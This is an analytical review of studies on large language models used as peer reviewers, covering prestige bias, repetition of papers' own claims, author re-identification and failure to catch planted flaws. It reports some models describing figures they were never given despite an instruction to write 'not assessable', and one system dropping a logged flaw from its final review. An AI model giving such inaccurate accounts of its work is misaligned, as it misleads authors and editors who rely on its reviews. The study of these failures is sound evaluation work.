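In an invented example, a model reviewing a paper attributed to MIT gives a probability of 5% to a rating of 5, 70% to a 6 and 25% to a 7. When the same paper is attributed to a university in Lagos, the probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%. The soft ratings (the probability-weighted averages) are 6.20 and 5.90, but the hard rating (the most probable one) is 6 both times, so comparing hard ratings would miss the difference. If a system samples its ratings instead of using the hard rating, the average of many reviews will show this difference.

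The researchers also varied the author's publication record (100 papers at leading venues or none) and seniority (a senior principal investigator or an undergraduate). Each cell in the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the version with higher standing scored higher, then the percentage in which the version with lower standing did. The rest were ties. The figures average the published results for accepted and rejected papers.

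| LLM reviewer | Institution, hard rating | Institution, soft rating | Publication record, hard rating | Seniority, hard rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 5 / 2 | 68 / 28 | 9 / 2 | 14 / 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14 / 10 | 53 / 44 | 23 / 5 | 19 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 / 2 | 53 / 35 | 12 / 1 | 11 / 3 |
| Mistral Small | 14 / 5 | 66 / 29 | 37 / 2 | 33 / 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 14 / 10 | 54 / 44 | 21 / 5 | 21 / 9 |
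| QwQ 32B | 22 / 10 | 51 / 30 | 44 / 3 | 29 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 / 1 | 59 / 27 | 19 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26 / 8 | not reported | 29 / 8 | 44 / 4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15 / 7 | not reported | 41 / 0 | 22 / 4 |

All nine models showed a statistically significant preference for the stronger institutions, but the evidence is limited for some of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reported interval implies that only 21 of the 252 papers had an untied result, 19 of them in favour of the stronger institutions.

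### Reading the hidden preference

Ministral 8B's hard ratings tied in 93% of the institution comparisons, while its soft ratings tied in only 4%. The researchers suggest that alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable output, may hide preferences for some institutions over others without removing them.

Rounding is a simpler explanation, because a preference worth a few hundredths of a point will rarely change a whole-number rating, whether or not anyone trained the model to be fair. The untied comparisons are consistent with this. With Ministral, the stronger institution won 75% of them on the hard rating and 71% on the soft rating, and none of the seven models with both measures showed a clearly stronger preference on the soft rating. The soft rating therefore shows the preference in many more comparisons, but does not show a stronger one.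 Testing the alignment explanation would require comparing the same model before and after alignment.

The soft results also can't show how large the preference is, because the researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places and counted any difference as a win. A gap of 0.01 points therefore counts as much as a gap of a full point.

### Institution, country and name

Each invented author had a name typical of the institution's country, so changing a paper's affiliation from MIT to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia also replaced an American name with an Ethiopian one. Part of the apparent effect of institutions could therefore be due to names or countries.

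Comparisons within a country suggest that the institution itself matters. With the same two German author names, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the paper higher than its counterparts in 26.4% of comparisons when the affiliation was TU Munich and 11.5% when it was Rostock. With the same American names, the figures were 25.9% for MIT and 6.2% for Savannah State. Country may still play some part, as Rostock did best of the weaker institutions with Gemini and GPT-4o Mini.

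The effect of gender was less consistent. The researchers gave each paper common English male and female names, with MIT or Gondar as the institution. QwQ 32B and Mistral Small mostly favoured women and Gemini mostly favoured men, but the gaps were usually a few percentage points. The significance tests covered only institutions.

For most models, publication record and seniority produced more lopsided results than institution did. GPT-4o Mini scored the author with 100 publications higher in 41% of comparisons and the author with no publications higher in fewer than 1%. A long publication record is better evidence of an author's past success than an employer is, but neither changes what the paper reports. These percentages come from smaller samples, apparently 63 papers for each combination of institution type and ICLR decision.

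### Decisions near the threshold

For four models, the researchers also checked whether adding an author line moved papers across an acceptance threshold based on the model's ratings of papers without author lines. They highlight that QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when the author was from a stronger institution. But it also accepted 17.5% of them when the author was from a weaker one, so most of these changes had little to do with prestige.

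If each percentage refers to half the sample, as seems likely from the numbers, the models accepted papers about 3 to 7 percentage points more often when they were attributed to stronger institutions rather than weaker ones. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B and largest for Gemini.

### Overcompensation

Some reviews mentioned the institution openly. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and gave the paper a 6, but an 8 when the author was from Peking University. QwQ 32B repeatedly called an affiliation with MIT or ETH Zurich a good sign.

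In a few cases, a paper scored higher when its author was from the weaker institution. QwQ gave one paper a 7 with an MIT author and an 8 with a Savannah State author, with a comment in the second review that this might be the authors' first submission to a top venue. The researchers call this overcompensation and suggest that fairness training may cause it.

The evidence for it is weak. The researchers chose three papers as illustrations, and QwQ's ratings favoured the weaker institution in 10% of all comparisons, probably by chance in some of them. The model's comments are also a poor guide to its ratings. For one paper, it wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this shouldn't affect the review, and it rated the paper one point below the version from Tsinghua. It wrote the same about another paper and rated it one point above the version from ETH Zurich.

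Overcompensation may be more common in larger models, or in tasks where need is relevant. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who could share an article, dataset or CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, largely because they favoured poorer countries. Two small open-weight models favoured the Global North. When the models considered one request at a time, they approved every one. The study is only indirect evidence about peer review, because poverty can be a reason to share an article but not to raise a soundness score.

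### A larger audit of one model

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested fewer papers with far more repetition. It combined each of ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with every pairing of 40 invented names and four universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, while Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, represented low prestige in the same two states. As editor, GPT-4o-mini gave a quality score and a rejection decision. As reviewer, it gave a quality score, comments and a recommendation. It assessed each combination 50 times on each of these five measures. Including 500 anonymous controls per measure, the study collected 402,500 responses.

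Low prestige reduced the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in all three groups of papers (0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences) and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often for authors from low-prestige universities, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.045).

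Differences by gender and race were at most 0.3% of the score, with one exception. Women fared worse relative to men at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones, by 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations. Both results held after correction.

The paper's main result is less secure. Naming any author reduced rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. The comparison depends on the 500 anonymous reviews, 41 of which (8.2%) recommended rejection. With 500 independent reviews, that rate would vary by about 1.2 points by chance, so a gap of 1.7 points could easily be noise. The reported standard error is only 0.35 points, probably because the researchers grouped responses by author name, which puts all the anonymous reviews in one group.

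To explore where the prestige penalty might come from, the researchers asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave authors at prestigious universities more publications and citations and was far more likely to give them tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. These results do not show that the same associations lowered another model's scores.

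### Famous names

In 2024, Ye and colleagues ran an earlier and simpler test with 500 papers. They inserted the original authors' names and institutions between the title and abstract, then replaced these with leading universities, well-known AI companies or three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun). LLM Review, one of the systems from their test of length, assessed every version. The share of papers rated 6 or higher rose from 36.8% to 40.8% with the universities, 41.6% with the companies and 41.2% with the prizewinners.

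These gains amount to between 20 and 24 papers. The researchers report no significance test. A net gain of 20 would be significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 100 papers in total had changed sides, counting both directions. The researchers also did not substitute obscure names, so they could not check whether fame or the substitution itself raised the ratings.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, found a similar pattern in economics. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 gave papers significantly higher ratings when they carried the name of a prominent male economist or an elite institution than when they were anonymous. The paper includes Claude 3.5 Haiku among the models with an institutional bias in one place but omits it in another, and it gives the number of papers tested as both 330 and 30.

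Some studies find little or no significant effect. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues cite a study in medicine that detected a small effect of affiliation, and another that found weak or non-significant effects, especially in open models.

### How large the effects are

The effect of author names on human reviewers is a useful benchmark for language models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Huber and colleagues (2022) invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior co-author. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the junior author's.

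The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a paper got a favourable outcome in its stronger version. A favourable outcome is acceptance, a rating of at least 6, or no recommendation to reject.

| Study | Comparison | Reviewer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues | Stronger or weaker institution | Four models | About 3 to 7 |
| Ye and colleagues | Famous or original authors and institutions | GPT-4o | 4.0 to 4.8 |
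| Howell and colleagues | High- or low-prestige university | GPT-4o-mini | 0.5 |
| Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues | Confident or hedged wording | Six models | 0.2 to 18.2 |
| Huber and colleagues | Laureate or unknown author | Human reviewers | 42.8 |

Standing affects these models about as much as tone affects GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (about 5 points each), and much less than tone affects Claude Sonnet 4.6 (18.2 points). Howell and colleagues' figure may be low because they used articles already published in a leading journal, few of which were at risk of rejection.

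Average scores also suggest that tone matters more to these models than the author's institution. Howell and colleagues used a 100-point scale, so a 1% penalty is at most one point, or a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Papers with confident wording scored 0.14 to 0.78 points higher than hedged ones, and Li and colleagues measured a gap of about half a point between assertive and cautious claims of novelty. But the hedged papers were an extreme case, and the tests of standing used older and often much smaller models. Running both tests on the same models and papers would show which matters more.

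The effect on human reviewers is far larger than any of these, but it comes from one manuscript and an unusually famous author, so it doesn't show that LLM reviewers are generally less influenced by status than people are.

### Standing claimed inside the paper

Authors can also signal standing in the text by writing "building on our earlier system", citing many of their own papers, or calling their method "state-of-the-art". None of the experiments covered here varied these signals separately. The publication-record test came closest, but it put the record beside the author's name, where few real papers would list it.

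Some of these phrases overlap with features that researchers have tested. "State-of-the-art" can act as a booster or a claim of novelty, so part of its effect may already appear in the measured effects of a confident tone and of assertive claims of novelty. It can also state the fact that a method beats all published results on a benchmark. A fair test would replace it with an equally strong plain statement, such as "the highest published accuracy on this benchmark". For self-citation, researchers could compare "we previously showed" with "Smith (2024) showed", keeping the reference and the claim the same. Any change in the score would then reflect the apparent track record rather than the evidence.

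### Removing names and its limits

The obvious remedy is to delete the author line. Howell and colleagues argue that this is easier to enforce for a model than for a person, because a model without web access has only the text it is given. They also expect it to work better than telling the model to be fair, because other studies have found such instructions unreliable.

Deleting a paper's header does not remove every clue to its authorship. For their experiments on wording, Li and colleagues had a language model strip names, affiliations, acknowledgements and identifying links from each paper's source files, then checked the edits by hand. This removes links to code, but a reference list full of one group's papers can still suggest who wrote the manuscript. A reviewing system that can search the web, as AAAI's could, may find the preprint.

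A model may also recognize an anonymized paper from its training data. GPT-4o-mini correctly named the authors for six of the ten anonymized articles that Howell and colleagues tested. It had no internet access, and the articles were published after its training data ended. The researchers attribute the result to earlier preprints, working papers and news coverage. After they altered the titles and abstracts, the model could no longer identify the authors.

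Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models can infer a paper's authors without having memorised them. They gave two open-weight models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025, after removing those that matched earlier preprints, and asked which of five researchers had written each paper. Only one of the five was an author.

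| Who chose | Other four candidates | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Any | 20% |
| Graduate researchers | Experts on similar topics | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Experts on similar topics | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | Experts on similar topics, from a stricter source | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers from any field | 69% |

The models did much better than chance, mostly by matching a paper's topic to the candidate researchers' known work, so they did worse when the candidates worked on similar topics. The comparison with people is less convincing because the twenty participants judged only 100 papers between them and did worse than random guessing.

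Choosing from five names is also easier than identifying an author without a list. When Gloire and Mitra let the models name authors freely, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. But the models recognised a paper's least-published author about as well as its most-published one, so the risk is not confined to famous researchers.

Neither study measured whether recognising an unnamed author changes the score. In a test based on Howell and colleagues' method, researchers could pick papers whose authors a model can name, alter the titles and abstracts until it can't, and compare the scores. They would need to make the same alterations to papers whose authors the model never recognised, as a control, because the new wording alone could change the scores.

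## Reviews that repeat the paper's own claims

An abstract may call a method "robust", and a closing section may concede that the authors tested it only on small models. An LLM reviewer can repeat both as its own findings, listing robustness as a strength and the small models as a weakness, without checking either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that the overall score rises with the share of positive comments in a review, so a paper that praises itself in the abstract will probably score higher if the reviewer repeats that praise.

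### Limitations that authors disclose

Some conferences, including NeurIPS, encourage authors to state the limitations of their work. Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers that did so and compared the stated limitations with each paper's human reviews and a review by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also listed the main criticisms in each text, paired those that made the same point and rated how similar they were. Only close pairs counted as matches. By this measure, the GPT-4o reviews matched the stated limitations 4.5 times as closely as the human reviews did.

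One of the papers presented NEFTune, a method that adds noise during language-model fine-tuning. Its authors conceded that they relied on one main benchmark, did little testing on larger models, used fixed training settings for most runs and could not fully explain why the method worked. The LLM review listed all four points as weaknesses.

The ratio of 4.5 does not mean that human reviewers overlooked these problems. The measure divides the number of matches by the number of points in one of the two texts. If that text is the review, a person who repeats two disclosed limitations and adds eight other criticisms gets a low score. Human reviewers may also see little use in repeating what authors have already admitted. But a disclosed limitation can be a paper's most serious weakness, in which case a good review should mention it.

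Authors could choose their own criticisms if LLM reviewers repeat the limitations a paper discloses. Ye and colleagues describe an author who admits to having no results on a certain dataset, runs that experiment after the submission deadline and has the answer ready when the reviewer raises the point. More serious problems might then get less attention. The researchers did not test whether disclosure changes the score. Comparing scores for the same papers with and without their limitations sections would show whether LLM reviewers penalise candour, as they seem to penalise heavy hedging.

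Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B also repeated limitations that the papers had already disclosed more than human reviewers did. All four models date from 2024, and it is unclear how far the result applies to 2026 models. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, still cites a 2024 study for the claim that LLM reviewers overemphasise minor limitations.

### Papers with parts missing

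If a review mostly restates the paper's own claims, removing the experiments should hardly change it. Ye and colleagues tested three reviewing systems, all using GPT-4o, on papers cut down to the title alone or to the title, abstract and introduction. The table shows the average rating and what appears to be the standard deviation across papers.

| Input | LLM Review | The AI Scientist | AgentReview |
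|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 ± 0.98 | 2.96 ± 0.28 | 4.83 ± 0.60 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 ± 0.58 | 3.36 ± 0.80 | 5.76 ± 0.42 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 ± 0.60 | 3.41 ± 0.91 | 5.82 ± 0.38 |

The abstract and introduction closed 77% to 94% of the gap between a title alone and a whole paper. LLM Review praised "a novel methodology" when given an empty file, though the other two systems recognised that the paper was empty.

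*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AgentReview's scores vary little and generally fall between 4 and 6, which may partly explain why it rated partial and whole papers similarly. But AgentReview rated bare titles a full point lower, so its scores can still drop when content is missing.

A similar average score for the introduction alone and the full paper is not necessarily a mistake. A reviewer who sees only the introduction could estimate the quality of the whole paper, and these estimates should average out to about the same score. But the scores should spread out once the reviewer sees the experiments, because some papers turn out better than their introductions suggest and others worse. The standard deviations barely changed for LLM Review and AgentReview and rose only slightly for The AI Scientist. This suggests that the experiments had little effect on the scores, although random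 variation also contributes to the spread. Even so, a conference reviewer should not estimate the quality of missing sections, because a manuscript that stops after its introduction has no evidence to assess.

The researchers repeated the test with the three open-weight models. All four models gave the introduction alone more than 95% of the whole paper's rating, and Llama 3.1 70B rated it higher than the whole paper. These percentages understate the gap, because LLM Review gave even a bare title 81% of the full paper's rating.

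Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had five newer open-weight models score the ideas in 26,391 papers from their titles, keywords and abstracts. The scores were almost unrelated to human ratings, with correlations of at most 0.15. Nine models, including gpt-oss-120b, then reviewed full texts, but their agreement with human reviewers did not improve in proportion to the extra information. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, and they overrated the papers that people rated lowest by about 4.5 to 6.2 points. These results are consistent with models relying on the abstract, but also with models judging full papers poorly for some other reason.

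*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, found that removing the reference list made models' soundness and presentation scores less accurate but improved their performance on some other tasks.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with and without the figures. The review form included an instruction to write "not assessable" if there were no figures, but half of the reviews written from text alone described the figures anyway. Authors usually explain their figures in the text, so some of these comments may have paraphrased the authors' own descriptions.

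### Answers drawn from the abstract

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, used GPT-4o to review all 290 submissions to a 2024 conference on wireless computing. On average, only 38.6% of its selections matched the conference's. To find out why, the researchers ran two experiments, each on a single paper.

Their system used retrieval, in which software splits papers into passages, stores them in a database and gives the model the passages that best match each question. In the first experiment, the database held five papers. The researchers made five versions of one of them, about anonymity in decentralised computing, each containing a different amount of the text. They asked GPT-4o whether the paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. When they supplied only the title, the model described a different paper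 in the database, about recognising names in Chinese text. Its answers were essentially the same whether it had the title and abstract, the introduction as well, or the whole paper. The researchers concluded that these three answers relied mainly on the abstract.

This is weak evidence about LLM reviewers in general. The question concerns background and importance, which abstracts and introductions are meant to explain, so a person might well have answered it from the same sentences. Retrieval may also have left most of the paper out of the model's input. A harder test would have given the model the whole paper and asked whether the experiments support the conclusions.

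### Praise with no data behind it

In the second experiment, Li, Hu and colleagues had a language model write sentences that exaggerated a paper's contribution without citing any data. They added the sentences to the abstract and conclusion and had GPT-4o give both versions a score out of 100, repeating the scoring five times.

| Version | Five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85, 85, 87, 87, 85 | 85.8 |
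| With added praise | 85, 92, 92, 85, 88 | 88.4 |

The gain of 2.6 points equals about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and it could easily be due to chance. Two of the five scores for the altered version were no higher than the original's lowest score, and a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.18. Even a clear difference would apply to only one paper and one model from 2024.

Larger studies suggest that the effect is real but depends on the kind of praise. Li, Wang and colleagues, who studied rhetoric in far more papers, found that assertive claims of novelty scored higher than cautious ones. But Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that a more confident tone added little or nothing to the scores of ordinary papers. Their rewrites had to leave each claim's strength unchanged, whereas an added sentence about a paper's importance makes a new claim. A reviewer that accepts this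 claim unchecked might raise the paper's score for significance or contribution, so sub-scores would be useful here too.

### How closely reviews follow the text

Another way to measure repetition is to compare the text of reviews with that of the papers. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers on which the reviewers had largely agreed. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote the same number of reviews. The researchers used embeddings to compare each part of a review with each section of its paper. The models' summaries and lists of strengths were generally closer to the paper than the human ones.

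They also extracted scientific terms, such as the names of methods and tasks, from each review and checked whether these appeared in the paper. For every 100 terms that appeared in the paper, human summaries had 38 to 48 that did not, depending on the conference and year, while GPT-4o's summaries had 23 to 27. Human reviewers therefore brought in more outside knowledge, or at least more of their own vocabulary.

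A summary should stay close to its source, so this result alone is not a criticism of the models. The result for strengths would matter more, but it is less consistent. At one of the conferences, GPT-4o used more outside terms than human reviewers did, both in strengths (53 against 45 per 100) and in weaknesses (98 against 69). Stock criticisms may explain some of this, since a remark about "scalability" can introduce a term that the paper never uses.

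The number of terms in each part of the review is more revealing. The table shows the averages for ICLR 2025.

| | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths, human reviewers | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| Weaknesses, human reviewers | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

Human reviewers wrote less praise and more criticism as papers got worse, while GPT-4o wrote about the same amount of each for every paper. Repeating the papers' own claims could explain the steady praise, because weak papers describe their contributions as fully as strong ones do. Or GPT-4o may simply have followed a template with a fixed number of points.

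Baumann and colleagues also found that newer models' criticisms of the same paper are more alike than those of human reviewers. This could be because the models all take their criticisms from the paper's own list of limitations, or because they have learned the same stock objections.

### Three explanations and a test

One explanation for these results is that the review depends mostly on the abstract and introduction, even though the model processes the whole paper. Another is that the model uses the whole paper but does not check its claims against its results, in which case it would often miss unsupported conclusions. A third is that the model does check the claims but gives what it finds little weight in the score.

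An experiment could tell these apart. Researchers would weaken the main result in a paper's tables and results section but leave the abstract and introduction unchanged, so that the claimed speed-up was still 2.5 times while the tables showed 1.1. An LLM would then review the altered paper. In a separate run, the prompt would also point out the mismatch, to show how much this lowers the score.

| Explanation | Review describes the new results | Review points out the mismatch | Score falls when the prompt points it out |
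|---|---|---|---|
| Review depends mostly on the abstract and introduction | No | No | Yes |
| Model uses the whole paper but does not check claims | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model checks but gives the mismatch little weight | Yes | Yes | Barely |

The mismatch would have to concern a central claim, because a fair reviewer might also ignore a small one.

Existing evidence counts against the strictest version of the first explanation in the table. Papers often state their limitations near the end, as NEFTune does, and the models still repeated them. Self-descriptions seem to affect the review wherever they appear. The evidence from incomplete papers fits either of the first two explanations.

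Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, and some of the errors made the abstract or introduction contradict the results. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check claims against the results, tables and figures. The increase suggests that the models can make some of these comparisons but often don't unless told to. They may have been unable to find the 78% they still missed.

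Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, so one explanation may not fit every model. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026. Alharbi measured scores only on the unaltered papers and error detection only on the altered ones, so the study can't show whether noticing an error lowers the score.

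## Whether a planted flaw changes the review

Comparing reviews of a sound and a flawed version of the same paper can also show whether the flaw lowers its score. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made this comparison with 133 papers and twelve reviewing systems, and found that errors in a paper's reasoning had no statistically significant effect on the reviews. The study first circulated in August 2025 and appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

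### Research logic

Dycke and Gurevych call the chain of reasoning in an empirical paper its research logic. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. A paper is sound if every link in this chain holds.

In an invented example, researchers prune a language model and measure its accuracy on three benchmarks (the method). Accuracy stays the same on all three (the results), so pruning does not hurt this model on these benchmarks (the conclusion). If the paper then claims that pruning is harmless for language models in general, that claim does not follow, because the conclusion covers only one model. Many unsound papers overclaim in this way.

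Judging a method takes knowledge of the field, but a reviewer can mostly check the later links from the paper alone. A lack of outside information therefore can't explain why a model misses a flaw in these links. Dycke and Gurevych also separate soundness from convincingness, since a paper can persuade readers through its authors' credibility or an appeal to emotion even if its logic fails.

### How the researchers planted flaws

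The researchers took accepted papers from six recent conferences on AI and language processing and used GPT-4o-mini to plant the flaws. The model first listed each paper's empirical findings, ranked them by importance and linked them to the conclusions and results behind them. It then broke one link in the chain behind the most important finding and edited the relevant passages, tables and captions to match. Another model call checked that the edit damaged the paper's soundness, read plausibly and changed nothing else. If the edit failed, the process moved to the next finding.

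Each paper could have up to three flawed copies, one for each kind of flaw:

| Broken part | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition | A speech model that beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a claim that the experiments do not support | A training method that raised accuracy by 5% now also achieves a 7% gain that nobody measured |
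| Result | Weakened or reversed a result, so that the conclusions no longer follow | ChatGPT's consistency score in a table falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

This produced 391 flawed copies. Three language-processing researchers judged a sample of 92 and found that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91% were plausible and 79% were minimal. But they often disagreed about the damage, with an agreement score of 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits were ambiguous, such as one that inserted the word "significant".

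### Harmless edits as a control

To measure how much reviews change for reasons other than a flaw, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 further copies with edits that left the content alone. These edits did one of four things:

- switched sentences between active and passive voice in 40% of paragraphs
- switched between American and British spelling in 40% of paragraphs
- added minor spelling and grammar mistakes to 20% of paragraphs
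- added stray spaces and moved tables and figure captions to the end of the paper

The harmless copies differed from the originals slightly more than the flawed ones did, by 771 characters on average against 579.

The researchers compared the review of every copy with the review of its original. They used a classifier to count how many topics related to research logic each review discussed. They also measured the share of positive statements, using GPT-4o-mini to label each statement as positive, negative or neutral, and the overall score. A reviewer that noticed the flaws should discuss soundness more, praise the paper less and lower its score, and these changes should be larger for flawed copies than for harmlessly edited ones. If scores fell by 0.3 points after flaws and by 0.2 points after harmless edits, only 0.1 points would count as a reaction to the flaws.

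### No significant effect

Nine of the twelve systems were general models given either a short reviewing prompt or one that included the conference's guidelines. TreeReviewer divides the work among several model calls, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer use models trained on peer reviews.

The paper shows the effects in box plots without giving numerical intervals. The closest thing to an effect size is a statistic the researchers call z:

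z = |average effect of flaws − average effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation of the effects of harmless edits

They calculated z for each measure and averaged the three values. The table also gives p-values for each measure before correction for multiple tests.

| Reviewing system | z | p, soundness topics | p, positive statements | p, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
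| GPT-4.1, short prompt | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4, short prompt | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek 14B, short prompt | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guidelines | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek 14B, guidelines | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3, guidelines | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
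| TreeReviewer | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4, guidelines | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3, short prompt | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Simulated ideal reviewer | 1.70 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Two of the 36 p-values for real systems are below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remains significant after correction. There may still be a small effect on tone, since six of the twelve p-values for positive statements are below 0.2, where chance would give two or three. The tests all use the same papers, though, so this is only weak evidence.

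The last row is a check on the method. The researchers paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of each original paper and, for the flawed copies, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The difference showed up in all three measures.

The harmless edits had almost no effect on average but a large effect on individual reviews. For ten of the systems, the researchers compared the points made in reviews of an original paper and a harmlessly edited copy. Only 27% to 57% of the points made in either review appeared in both. The software that matched the points was right about 78% of the time, so some of the mismatch is measurement error. Even so, changing a paper's spelling or layout could replace much of its review, and breaking its argument had no clearly greater effect.

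### What the average could hide

A system may have noticed some of the flaws even if its average score did not change significantly. Suppose it noticed 15% of them and lowered the score by one point each time, so that its average score fell by 0.15. If the score differences between two versions of a paper had a standard deviation of one point, a study of this size would find that drop significant only about six times in ten, even before correction for multiple tests. All twelve systems are unlikely to have reacted this strongly without producing a significant result, but one or two could have.

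The simulated ideal reviewer makes the test look more sensitive than it was. Its reviews of the original and the harmless copy made nearly the same points (96% overlap), so its reaction to the flaw stood out clearly. The reviews of a real system that caught every flaw would also vary for unrelated reasons, so its z would probably be lower.

Some effects may also have cancelled out. Planted flaws such as a claim to beat all existing models, or an added 7% gain, make a paper look more impressive. A system that accepted such claims might raise its score, while one that checked them would lower it. Dycke and Gurevych pooled the three kinds of flaw in their main analysis, so they could not separate the effects of these flaws from those of weakened results.

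### A later test on the same papers

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested newer systems on 115 of these papers, each with one planted flaw. A flaw counted as detected if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The table shows the share of flaws detected.

| System | Underlying model | Finding | Conclusion | Result | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, second version | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 27% | 26% | 21% |
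| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 26% | 20% | 19% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained on reviews | 12% | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained on reviews | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained on reviews | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained on reviews | 24% | 27% | 29% | 27% |

ProReviewer, the researchers' own system, keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak or invalid as it reads further. It did best despite using a small model, which suggests that checking claims step by step helps, but it still missed almost three-quarters of the flaws. It sometimes recorded a flaw in its log and then left it out of the final review.

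These results are compatible with the earlier null result, because a system that mentions one flaw in five may barely change its average score. They do not fully repeat the earlier test, because Fang and colleagues measured how often reviews mentioned the flaws, not whether scores changed. A stock complaint about overclaiming could also match a planted flaw by chance, and reviews of the versions without planted flaws would show how often that happens. No study appears to have repeated the whole comparison, with harmless edits and scores, on the strongest models of 2026.

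### Whether the flaws were fair

Some of the planted flaws are so slight that a fair reviewer might overlook them, such as a consistency score of 0.807 instead of 0.907, or a causal verb where the evidence is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the three systems using Qwen3.5-397B caught only about a tenth of the flaws in findings, which often consist of a few words.

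The small size of a planted flaw only partly explains why models miss it. Alharbi planted sentences that reversed a trend, such as saying accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising, and neither of his two models noticed any of them in an ordinary review. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, graded their planted errors from subtle to blatant and found that the best systems caught more than half of even the subtle ones, while the weakest missed nearly all the blatant ones.

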